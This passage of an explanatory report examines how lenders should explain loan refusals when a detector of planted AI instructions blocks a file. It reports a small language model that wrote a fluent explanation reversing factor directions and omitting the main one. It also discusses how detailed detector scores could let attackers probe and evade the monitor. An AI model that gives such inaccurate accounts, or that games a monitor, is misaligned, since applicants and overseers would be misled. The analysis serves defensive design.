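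#### Reasoning, and asking for every rule

The strongest models gave explanations that could work for 92% to 99% of the refusals with several reasons, while the smallest models did so for 23% to 70%. Four open models scored between 40% and 77% without reasoning first, and between 89% and 99% with it. Reasoning helped less when a refusal had four or more independent reasons, and six of the nine models that Arunkumar ran with reasoning or counted among the strongest then fell below 80%. In the United States, a lender that stops at four reasons, as the CFPB's commentary encourages, may leave out one that still bars the applicant.

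Asking for every rule behind the refusal helped all 14 open models that had much room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Most of the small models then also cited more facts unrelated to the refusal. Asking for a counterfactual helped much less. When Arunkumar asked three small models what exactly the person would need to change, their results changed by −6 to +2 points. Giving the same models a computed list of every reason brought their average to 95%.

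The test behind all of these figures is lenient, because an explanation passes if *some* change to the facts it cites would work, even one it never suggests. Arunkumar therefore also applied the exact changes that the explanations proposed. Under the prompt that asked what to change, following the advice as written led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time. When the models were given the smallest working change and only had to pass it on, following their advice led to approval 30% to 69% of the time. Thirteen models, including two from the strongest group, also wrote explanations addressed to the applicant, and their advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases.

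#### How far the results apply to a monitor

The study has some weak points. Qwen3-14B extracted the facts from every explanation, including the ones it wrote, though a human check of 200 explanations led to the same verdict 95% of the time. Nobody checked by hand how well it extracted the proposed changes. The rules are simplified versions of real ones, the cases are invented combinations of facts, and no real applicant tried to follow the advice.

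None of the seven systems combined a monitor with a credit model, so applying the results to Ben is an inference. The proposition should still apply, because it requires only that the process always treat the same file the same way. Ben's refusal has two sufficient reasons: the sentence in the letter, and his income, debt ratio and missed payments taken together. These reasons share no facts, so an explanation can be useful to him only if it cites the sentence and at least one of the three figures.

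The failure rates are less likely to carry over. A lender with one monitor and one credit model has only two stages to describe, and the models in the study did much better with two reasons than with four. But they were usually given the full rules. When Arunkumar withheld the rules from the best of the open models, its success rate fell from 97% to 58%. A model writing to Ben from only the monitor's verdict would have even less information, since it would have neither the credit formula nor his score.

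## Do such explanations help a person contest the outcome?

Advice on how to get a loan next time presupposes that the lender was right to refuse this time. Ana has no reason to accept that, because a detector misclassified a harmless sentence her employer wrote. She may want the lender to withdraw its refusal instead of telling her how to reapply.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes contestability from justification and recourse. *Justification*, in the paper's sense, concerns whether an institution should be using a model at all, which developers have to show through testing and audits. *Recourse* helps a person get a better decision in future. *Contestability* means giving people information that they can use as grounds to demand that an institution revoke, or at least review, a past decision.

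Ana's lender would have to tell her different things to justify the block, give her recourse and help her contest it. The detector's false alarm rate is relevant to justification, but a detector that is right about 99% of letters can still be wrong about hers. Telling her a wording that would get past the detector gives her recourse. To contest the block, she needs to know which sentence caused it and what the lender took that sentence for.

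Recourse also assumes that both sides want the same thing, but a lender may prefer that Ana never finds its mistake. Huang and Grote therefore ask how strong her evidence must be. They adopt a *triggering* standard, under which she gets a review if her evidence shows a serious possibility of error. An *overturn* standard would require enough evidence to reverse the decision.

### Should people have a right to an explanation?

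Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, defends a moral right to explanation that doesn't depend on the law. On this account, a right has to protect an important interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives without imposing too great a burden. The interest at stake here is *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to represent your interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules, and get mistakes corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this because nobody tells him the charge or the rules of the court. Vredenburgh applies the right to institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods, and this seems to cover mortgage lenders.

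Evidence of a mistake may not be enough to help a person contest a decision. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest mark, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer as a father and wouldn't have recognised the score as grounds for a complaint. They would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

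The payslip sentence is rather like Behm's score. Ana may not know how to respond if the lender says only that the sentence triggered a block. If the lender also explains that the detector looks for text planted to steer an AI, she can reply that her employer was correcting a payslip.

Tailoring explanations to each person is expensive, and giving everyone the same simple explanation may be useless. Vredenburgh would require only a high-level account of the rules and the reasons for them, with free experts to help people use it. Such an account can be enough. For example, an Australian welfare system estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Anyone who knew the method could see what was wrong with it.

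#### The case against

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that institutions can supply the explanations such arguments call for. With a complex model, it may be impossible to find out which factors made a difference. People may also want to know the reason behind a factor. A lender might favor a long loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because wealthier people tend to have one, which is arguably less fair. But software has no reasons of its own, and Taylor compares asking it for reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. Institutions would also have to disclose far more than bank managers were required to. Taylor would rather judge automated decisions by their results.

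These objections have less force in Ana's case. Occlusion can find the sentence that made the difference, and the lender has a reason for blocking planted instructions even if its detector has none. American bank managers have also had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. It is sensible to compare detectors by their results, but a good average wouldn't get Ana her loan. Taylor also concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on results would protect individuals' autonomy.

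*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, there is no such right. The versions it considers include a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)* summarises the objection: a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. A right that got Ben a flawless account of the detector but nothing about his missed payments would be poorly targeted.

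Huang and Grote grant that explanations can be costly and hard for laypeople to use, but they reply that the critics' alternatives, such as having independent bodies certify models, leave the affected person with nothing they can do.

### What makes a decision wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make a lender reverse a refusal by the lender's own standards. Let y be 1 if the applicant would in fact repay and 0 if not, let x be the applicant's true details, and let τ be the chance of repayment that the lender requires. They then distinguish:

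- the *normatively correct* decision: approve if y = 1, refuse if y = 0
- the *epistemically correct* decision: approve if P(y = 1 given x) > τ, otherwise refuse
- the *actual* decision: approve if the model's estimate, based on the details on file, is above τ.

A decision is "normatively correct" here if it fits the lender's aim of lending to people who repay, whether or not it is morally right. Suppose the lender requires at least an 80% chance of repayment, and 85% of people with Ana's details repay. Approving her is epistemically correct. If she then loses her job and defaults, the approval was normatively incorrect, even though the lender took no more risk than it intended.

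Freiesleben and colleagues rank four things that a refused applicant might manage to show, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether this person would repay | Evidence the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what this person's details warrant | Wrong details on file, or equally good models that disagree |
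| Somewhere contestability | The decision on some similar file is wrong | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimate for some similar file is wrong | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

### Why explanations point only to an error nearby

Suppose a counterfactual shows that a lender refused an applicant earning £39,900 but would have approved them at £40,000. The applicant objects that people this similar should get the same decision. If that is right, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but the mistake could be the approval. Similar people also don't always have to be treated the same. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

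With LIME, the applicant might learn that asking for a larger loan would have raised their estimated chance of repaying, which seems backwards. If LIME's simple formula fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some similar application. This is even weaker grounds for contesting the outcome, because an estimate can be wrong without changing any decision. If the model returns 95% when the correct figure is 90%, the applicant is approved either way.

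An Anchor is a set of conditions under which a model nearly always returns the same result for similar inputs. For example, a model may refuse nearly all applicants with two missed payments. An applicant may believe that a high salary is a sufficient reason to approve. If enough people have both a high salary and two missed payments, the model must by that standard be wrong about some of them, though not necessarily about this applicant.

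The logic is sound, but how far it applies depends on whether an explanation must give grounds for overturning a decision or only for reviewing it. Huang and Grote require only grounds for review, and an error in a nearby case might provide those even though it won't overturn a refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside moral objections. If a counterfactual shows that an employer would have interviewed an applicant had he been white, Huang and Grote think that alone may justify demanding a reversal, however accurate the model's predictions are.

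### Three kinds of evidence that should count

#### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same process, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and all perform about equally well. Sixty refuse an applicant and 40 approve. If approval is correct, 60 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 40 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this person. In general, the minimum chance of error is the smaller of the two shares, assuming the details on file are right. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell people about such disagreement.

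But the bound applies to a model picked at random, and the lender's model has already refused the applicant. If 95 of the 100 models would approve, the bound falls to 5%, although a refusal by one of the other five looks far more like a fluke than a refusal shared by 60. It would be more useful to tell applicants what share of the models disagrees with the lender's. Even if the models split evenly, that seems a better reason to review the application than to approve the loan.

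#### Wrong details

An applicant has a much stronger case for reversal if they can prove that the details on file are wrong and that the model would approve the application with the correct ones. The lender could then resist only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues propose showing people the data held about them and letting them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

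#### Evidence the model never considered

A model uses a fixed list of details, but a person may have other relevant facts. A student accused of having AI write an essay can produce earlier drafts, and a professor would take them into account. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts *overruling evidence* if they change the epistemically correct decision. Their argument uses a principle associated with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence.

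They also offer a theorem that, with ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. This holds if the lender approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay, but it can fail for a stricter lender. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and has 200 applicants, each with an 85% chance. It approves them all and makes 30 bad loans. New evidence then divides the applicants into 100 people with a 95% chance and 100 with a 75% chance. The lender approves the first group, of whom 5 default, and refuses the second, of whom 75 would have repaid, so it now makes 80 mistakes instead of 30.

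The lender is still better off. An 80% threshold suits a lender that loses four times as much from a bad loan as from turning away a good customer. If turning away a good customer costs 1 unit, the total cost of the lender's mistakes falls from 120 to 95. So lenders have a reason to consider new evidence, but that evidence can count against applicants as well as for them.

#### Does the GDPR already give people this evidence?

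Freiesleben and colleagues think it arguably does. They connect overruling evidence with the right to express one's point of view, and access to one's data with the GDPR's aim of correcting inaccuracies. The CJEU's remark about variations in the data gives some support for letting people try alternative inputs. A right to hear about disagreeing models is harder to justify, since many lenders would have to train those models first.

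### Contesting the verdict and contesting the outcome

These definitions are about repayment, but a detector of planted instructions predicts whether somebody wrote a sentence to steer the AI, so y is 1 if they did. A monitor's verdict can be much easier to contest than a credit score, because Ana's employer can confirm today why the sentence is in the letter, while nobody can know yet whether she will repay a loan.

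An occlusion map tells Ana which sentence to ask her employer about. It doesn't prove that the alarm was false, because a genuine planted instruction would also have a high score. The map and her own account should be enough to trigger a review, and her employer's confirmation is overruling evidence that should reverse the verdict. This fits the view of Freiesleben and colleagues that explanations must be combined with other evidence, though the explanation is more useful here than in most of their examples.

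Ben has the same map, and his employer can make the same phone call. The lender withdraws the alarm, scores his file for the first time, gets 530 and refuses him again. He has successfully contested the verdict but still has no loan. To contest the second refusal, he would need evidence about his finances. For instance, if one of the missed payments belonged to another man with the same name, correcting the record would raise his score to 560. The map doesn't show that error, and he may not think to look for it while he believes the letter was the only problem.

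Dan would gain nothing by contesting the alarm, because the loan officer had already dismissed it before refusing him.

### Which errors do counterfactuals miss?

Of the ways a decision can go wrong that Huang and Grote consider, discrimination is the best case for counterfactuals, but firms rarely give out the ones that reveal it. Counterfactuals meant for recourse have to vary features that people can change, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns features they can't, such as race or age. Checking each of those features separately isn't enough. An employer's model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With five suspect features, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

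A model may also be reliable in general but wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. A counterfactual explanation that his risk rating would be lower if he were not vegan would help him only if he knew enough medicine to see why the link between vegan diets and low iron doesn't apply to him.

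Mistakes in the data are the hardest to catch with a counterfactual. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual reveals the error only if it happens to mention that ratio and gives a limit she knows she already meets.

Ana could do even worse. If the monitor removes her letter and the lender's AI uses the incorrect payslip, it gives her an income of 36,000, a debt ratio of 50% and a score of 542. Three single changes would each get her approved:

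| Counterfactual | Score | Ana's true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 45,000 | 560 | 40,000 |
| Debt ratio of 41% | 560 | 45% |
| No missed payments | 572 | One missed payment |

All three are accurate, and none would make her suspect a mistake, because her true figures don't meet any of these conditions. Yet correcting her income and debt ratio together gives 560, so the lender should have approved her. If the lender had shown her the line "income: 36,000", she would have spotted the error at once. Huang and Grote likewise recommend that lenders confirm the record with the applicant.

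#### Letting people ask their own questions

Since no single counterfactual serves everyone, Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own and test them on the model. The number of tests would be limited to protect private data and the model itself. Behm could have asked about his personality test and then about his race, and the employer could not have picked only the answers that suited it.

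People may not know what to ask, just as a patient with a headache may not know which of their habits matter. Huang and Grote therefore propose giving people case workers who have legal, statistical and specialist knowledge, an idea they take from Vredenburgh. They admit that this raises the cost but don't say what cost would be too high.

With a monitor, it matters which system people can query. If Ben could query only the detector, he could use all his allowed queries on rewording the letter. If he could query the complete process, he could ask once what would have happened without that sentence and learn that he still wouldn't have got the loan. A case worker could run any queries about wording, so that attackers don't have access to them.

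### What did legal experts think of such explanations?

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in the GDPR and AI to judge explanations of loan refusals by a model trained on German credit data. They contacted about 30 specialists, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts answered the questionnaire as if they were the bank's own legal consultant.

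Everyone saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals made with the DICE method, and a pair of if-then rules made with the LORE method.

| Explanation | Would it let the customer contest the refusal? | Would it let them check that the refusal was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | No | No |
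| SHAP, individual refusal | Evenly split | No |
| Counterfactuals (DICE) | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| Rules (LORE) | As many said no as were undecided | Mixed |

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. One thought the counterfactuals would be great for making a customer happy but couldn't see how they would help anyone assess discrimination. Another thought customers could use the SHAP chart to contest a decision even without understanding it, because they would know where to ask further questions. Ana could use an occlusion map in a similar way.

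The small majority for counterfactuals seems to contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, but the experts may have applied a lower standard, such as whether the customer would have something to raise with the bank. Only six experts saw the counterfactuals. The study collected opinions about an invented case, so it can't show whether real customers would win more disputes. None of the explanations concerned a monitor.

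Each expert judged two refusals, one of a customer who really was a high risk and one of a customer who wasn't. Their answers didn't differ noticeably between the two, so an explanation can apparently look about as good or as bad whether or not the refusal was a mistake.

### Would a justification be better?

Two of the interviewed experts argued strongly for adding a justification to the explanations. Górski, who reads a duty to justify individual refusals into the Consumer Credit Directive, borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the *context of justification*, which is how they defend it. Nobody expects a judge to describe which neurons fired or how their mind wandered during the hearing, but in Górski's view technical explanations of AI often amount to that kind of description. They exist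 mainly to help developers find bugs, and a firm that passes them on to customers may formally comply with the law without giving them anything they can dispute.

Despite the title, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* doesn't call for abolishing technical explanations. Górski wants a justification to accompany them.

The requirement would help Ana a lot. To justify the refusal, her lender would have to set out her income, her debts and its own lending rules, and would then find that she qualified. She might get her loan without anyone discussing the detector.

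Ben's case illustrates an argument for technical explanation. His lender could justify the refusal by citing his two missed payments and his score of 530, below the pass mark of 560. These figures would be correct and would support the refusal, but the lender hadn't looked at any of them when it refused him, so they weren't its actual reasons. If the lender's staff always wrote such justifications after a block, they might never notice that the detector kept stopping harmless files.

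Górski accepts that biases and intuitions can influence a judge without appearing in the written reasons. People contesting a decision may need to know about those influences. Justifications written by language models carry the same risk. Górski thinks such justifications are possible in principle but warns that they may only seem convincing, and proposes adding a layer of logical rules that encodes common credit cases and expert knowledge of how the system works. This could stop a model from citing a lending rule that doesn't exist. But if the letter cited a real rule that the lender had never applied to Ben, somebody would have to compare the letter with the record of what the monitor and the credit model did to find the error.

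## What should an explanation contain when a monitor took part?

An explanation of a refusal has to cover every stage that could have caused it. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a group of European consumer organisations, asks firms to give the purpose of the AI system, the specific data it used, and how it used them to reach the outcome. The explanation should also enable people to complain. When a monitor took part, the firm has to describe both systems and how they interact.

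| What to include | Why the person needs it | Does an occlusion map of the monitor show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which stages acted on the file, and in what order | To know whether anyone assessed their finances | No |
| Which stages would have refused it alone | To know whether fixing one problem is enough | No |
| The data each stage used | To spot mistakes | Only the text the monitor read |
| Every independent reason | To avoid fixing one and failing on another | Only the monitor's |
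| What the person can change or dispute | To reapply or object | Only wording to ask about |
| Who can review the refusal and overrule it | To get a mistake corrected | No |

The fourth row follows from the finding that people can act on a true reason and still be refused. Arunkumar recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions name every reason, or at least mention that there is more than one. Such explanations need more space. Having three small language models address the applicant hardly made their explanations more useful while they were limited to two to four sentences. Without the limit, the share of explanations that could lead to approval rose by 10 to 25 percentage points.

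Sometimes an honest explanation has to tell applicants that they can do nothing to change the decision. In the three benefit systems Arunkumar studied, between 45% and 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons rested on facts the applicant couldn't reasonably change. A notice that lists only things to fix would be misleading in those cases.

### Notices for Ana and Ben

A notice that reports only the occlusion map would be the same for both:

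> Our security software gave your employer's letter a score of 0.91 and blocked it. The words "Please disregard the earlier payslip" influenced the score most (0.69). Your account number (0.03) and salary line (0.01) had little influence.

Now suppose the lender has run each file again with the flagged sentence removed. It could write to Ana:

> We refused your application because our security software blocked your file before we had assessed your finances. The software looks for text that someone has planted to steer our AI, and it reacted to "Please disregard the earlier payslip" in your employer's letter. We have now assessed your finances. Your income is 40,000, your debt payments take 45% of it, and you have missed one payment. That gives you 560 points, which is our pass mark, so the letter is the only obstacle. Please tell us if any of these figures is wrong. If your employer confirms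 the letter, we will approve the loan. Our review officer can overrule the software and will take your call.

If Ana received only the map, she might assume her finances were too weak and give up. From the longer notice, she would learn that one phone call from her employer should be enough. That notice is also awkward for the lender, because if it knew all this before refusing her, it would have done better to call the employer first.

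Ben's notice could open with the same paragraph and continue:

> We have since assessed your finances. Your income is 40,000, your debt payments take 45% of it, and you have two missed payments. That gives you 530 points, and our pass mark is 560, so we would have refused the loan even without the problem with the letter. Besides a new letter, you would need to cut your debt payments from 18,000 to 12,000 a year, or earn 48,000 with the same payments. If one of the missed payments is not yours, you can tell us, because correcting it would bring you to 560. Our review officer can reconsider both the block and the score.

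The map alone would have sent Ben to his employer and told him nothing about his score.

Both notices separate the reason for the refusal from what the lender worked out later. American lenders need to do this because they may cite only factors they actually considered. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the American notices are also meant to discourage discrimination, because lenders know they will have to explain themselves. This deterrent would be much weaker if lenders could substitute a reason they found afterwards.

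### What the lender has to record

The lender can't write Ben's notice from the monitor's log alone. It needs a record of:

- the file as it arrived
- the monitor's version, threshold, score and verdict, and what the lender's software did in response
- the decision system's version and result, or a note that it never ran
- the decision system's result with the monitor switched off, with the date and version of that run
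- anyone who reviewed the file, what they read and what they decided.

Logs can contain errors that are easy to miss. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of AI systems on invented financial tasks. For the Claude models, the logs listed a temperature of zero, a setting that reduces randomness, but the requests had never included it. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default label, which looked the same in the log as a real decision. A lender using software with that flaw might tell an applicant that its AI had refused them when the software had only failed to read the AI's answer.

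Records can also be incomplete without appearing so. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) deleted steps from the records of 48 completed runs by agents that checked whether accounts matched. The damaged records still agreed perfectly with one another because each was missing the same steps. A check for missing compulsory steps caught only half of the damaged records, while comparing each record with a separate list of the steps the software had completed caught them all. A lender should therefore probably keep the monitor's log and the decision system's log separately and compare them.

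Detailed records create a privacy risk. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for testing agents, removes sensitive values before it saves a recording. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, keep reason codes and *digests*, which are short codes computed from a document that change if the document changes. A digest can help show that Ana's letter hasn't changed since the block, but nobody can recover the payslip sentence from it. The lender usually has to keep the application anyway, so it could store the letter with the application, under the usual access controls, and put only the digest in the log.

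### Running the file again without the monitor

The lender already has a credit assessment to report for Carla and Dan, but it has to make one for Ana and Ben. It has to work from a copy of the file in which the flagged sentence is reworded so that a real attack couldn't steer the result. The lender should also disconnect any tools that could send a letter or pay out a loan.

The model fees should be small. Khatchadourian's banking experiment in *DFAH-Bench* scheduled 1,080 simulated conversations, most using one DeepSeek model, and cost about $27, or 2.5 cents per conversation. At that price, a lender that blocked 1,000 files a month and ran each file five times would pay about $126 a month. Loan files may be longer and the model more expensive, and the figure excludes human review, which would probably cost much more.

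#### When the answer changes

The invented lender's formula always gives the same score for the same three figures, but an AI has to read those figures from the documents first. If the AI misread Ana's debt ratio as 46%, she would get 558 points and fail. Ben is 30 points short, so a small misreading wouldn't change his result. A lender should therefore have somebody check the figures by hand when a rerun lands near the pass mark.

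An agent that makes the whole decision is harder to rerun. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 invented cases, half about suspicious transactions and half about faulty financial data.

| Average share of runs that matched the most common result | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools used, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
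| Tools, what the agent asked them, and what they returned | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Each case was run three times, so a single run with a different decision lowers that case's score by only a third. The averages in the first row could therefore mean that the decision changed in as many as 15% of Terra's cases and 17% of Sonnet's.

The lower rows matter for the explanation because an agent can reach the same decision from different evidence. In one case, Sonnet used the same four tools in the same order and passed the problem to a human in all three runs. But the wording of one search varied between runs, so it found no history in one run and a record of 50 earlier cases in the other two. If an agent refused Ben in both the original run and the rerun, its reasons in the rerun might still differ from the original ones.

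One rerun is therefore weak evidence about an agent. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs would all agree 73% of the time, and eight only 43%. A lender could run a file ten times and report the split to whoever reviews the file. If seven runs approve Ben and three refuse him, the lender should have a person decide rather than tell him that it would have approved him.

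Even if a system gives the same answer every time, that doesn't show the answer is right. In *DFAH-Bench*, one gate that checked a banking agent's actions gave its most common verdict 98.7% of the time but matched the written rules in only 54.5% of its usable answers. Ana's detector could likewise return 0.91 every time and still be wrong about her letter.

#### When the system has changed

Ben might complain six months later, and by then the vendor may have updated the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, treats rerunning an old prompt a month later as a new experiment and doesn't guarantee an exact repeat of calls to a model on someone else's servers. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) avoids the problem by saving every answer from the model and its tools and reusing those answers in the replay.

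That works for Carla, whose file went through the credit assessment, but not for Ben, whose file was never assessed and so has no saved answers. The lender would do best to run the assessment on the day of the block and save the result. If it waits, it also has to decide whether to use Ben's credit record as it was on that day or as it is now, because an extra payment or a correction in the meantime could change the result.

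### When no firm has the whole record

Suppose Ben's lender will grant a mortgage only if he has life insurance, and both the lender and the insurer rent detectors from the same vendor. The insurer's detector blocks a letter from his doctor, so he gets no policy and no mortgage. The vendor knows which version of the detector ran. The insurer has his medical answers and knows what happened after the block. The lender may know only that he has no insurance. This is the gap that troubled the court in *SCHUFA*, with one more firm involved.

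No firm could write the full notice alone, but each could explain its own stage, and the lender could give Ben a list of the stages, who ran each one and whom to contact. This would be better than pooling all the firms' information, since the lender doesn't need Ben's medical history to explain a refused mortgage. The lender would still have to tell him whether he would have got the mortgage with insurance.

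The contract with the vendor would have to provide for reruns. The firms need the old version of the detector to remain available for as long as customers can complain, or at least a promise that the vendor will run it for them. A version number may not be enough to show which model ran, because Khatchadourian could not verify which model weights a provider had used for each request. If a vendor sells a model and its safety filter as a single service, the lender may be unable to switch off the filter. The lender would then have to reword the letter and see what happens.

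### Can a language model write the notice?

A lender with a complete record might ask a language model to turn it into a letter. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system and checked one of its explanations closely. They trained five models on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and combined them into one prediction of default. For each applicant, they averaged the SHAP and LIME scores of each detail and gave the four most influential details, marked as raising or lowering risk, to phi-2, a small Microsoft language model with 2.7 billion parameters. They told it to explain the prediction in two or three sentences.

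The applicant in the audited case was 34, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The system put the chance of default at 94%.

| Detail | Effect on predicted risk | What phi-2 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loan | Raised it (+0.330) | Nothing |
| Venture as the purpose | Lowered it (−0.072) | Raised it |
| Income | Lowered it (−0.057) | Raised it |
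| Age | Lowered it (−0.009) | Raised it |

The model also cited home ownership, and it correctly gave the direction of renting's effect. But it reversed the direction of the other three factors it named and left out the main one, whose influence was almost three times that of the next largest. One factor it named, age, was not among the four details it had been given as the main influences. The explanation was fluent enough to pass a casual reading. An applicant who believed it might have changed the purpose of the loan when the obvious step was to borrow less.

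Pratama and Tseng make clear that this single case gives no failure rate. Phi-2 is also tiny and dated by late-2026 standards, and a current model would probably copy four plus and minus signs correctly. But their remedy takes so little work that a lender should use it with any model. Before the lender sends an explanation, a program checks that every factor in it was on the list, that each has the right direction, and that the most important one is included. If the text fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead.

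Those checks compare the letter with the scores behind it, so they can't detect a stage that the scores leave out. A letter to Ben that described the detector's map correctly would pass all three. The lender should also check the letter against the stages and reasons listed in its record, and run any advice in the letter through the complete process. If the advice told Ben to get a new letter from his employer, the program would make that change, get another refusal, and block the letter to Ben.

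Some explanations omit a relevant factor because its score is low. In Pratama and Tseng's system, an earlier default ranked sixteenth out of 17 inputs, apparently because the lender's own loan grade already reflected it. They warn that a notice citing only the grade could be accurate about the model and "still misleading about the decision".

### Reasons for saying less

#### Helping people evade the monitor

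An attacker who learns which words set off a detector can try others. Zhu and Wang say that an adversary can exploit detailed feedback, and suggest giving an agent only rough error messages and giving auditors separate access to the details. Arunkumar accepts that full reasons can help someone probe a computer system's access rules, but thinks the balance is different for decisions about benefits, where a person who is told only one of three reasons may lose time and money on a hopeless new application.

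Loans are closer to benefits in this respect, though fraud gives lenders more reason for caution. The notices above protect the detector better than the map does. The map gives a score to two decimal places and the influence of each part, so an attacker could adjust a sentence and see the score fall. The longer notices give the sentence and the purpose of the check but leave out the score and threshold, which Ana doesn't need. An attacker would learn from them that one sentence failed.

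Deciding what to disclose is harder with a fraud screen. Telling an applicant that their stated income doesn't match an earlier application lets an honest person explain that they have a new job, but it also lets a fraudster make the figures match next time. The lender could name income as the problem without giving the earlier figure. That seems a reasonable compromise for a first notice, provided a reviewer can discuss the figure once the applicant has proved who they are.

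#### Suspicions of money laundering

Sometimes the law forbids the explanation. Under the European Union's new anti-money-laundering rules, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), a bank may not tell a customer that it has assessed their activities as suspicious, that it is sending a report to the authorities, or that an analysis may be under way (*Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure*, 2024). The rules mostly apply from July 2027, but national laws already contain similar bans.

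The ban doesn't exempt every automated check from explanation. *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) allows firms to use AI in these decisions, but requires meaningful human intervention before they refuse to take someone on as a customer. The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicion report. So a bank that refuses someone because it couldn't confirm their identity can generally tell them so.

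If a bank can't give the real reason, it shouldn't invent a false one. But omitting the reason can also reveal the suspicion, because a customer whose list of stages has a gap may guess why if every other refused customer gets a full list. The bank could state in every notice that the law sometimes prevents it from disclosing certain checks. Article 73 allows disclosure to supervisors, so they can examine what the customer can't see. These rules wouldn't justify Ana's lender in withholding its reason, because its monitor detects planted instructions, not money laundering.

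#### Trade secrets

A vendor may regard the workings of its detector as a trade secret, and a lender may feel the same about its credit formula. In the EU, neither can settle the matter simply by refusing to answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out a procedure for information that a firm owes a person under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR but considers protected:

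1. The firm gives the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court handling the case.
2. The authority or court weighs the person's right to an explanation against the firm's secrets, or against the privacy of other people whose data the material contains.
3. It decides how much the person may see, which can be all of the material or part of it.

Whether to withhold information to protect a trade secret has to depend on the particular case. Austria had a law that generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR rules this out. Protecting a secret also shouldn't leave the person with no information at all.

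The procedure could help where several firms share the record, because a data protection authority can demand information from both the firm responsible for the data and a vendor that processes it for that firm. The authority could compare the vendor's log with the lender's letter. It could also look at other applicants' files, without showing them to Ana, to see whether the detector stops letters like hers unusually often.

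It would probably come too late to save her loan. More than five years after Dun & Bradstreet lost in the Austrian court, the CJEU was still explaining what the company had to tell CK. A lender wanting to avoid such a dispute could start with the notices above. Ana's discloses a pass mark and her own score, and Ben's discloses a little about how the lender weighs debt against income, but neither contains the formula or anything about how the detector works internally.
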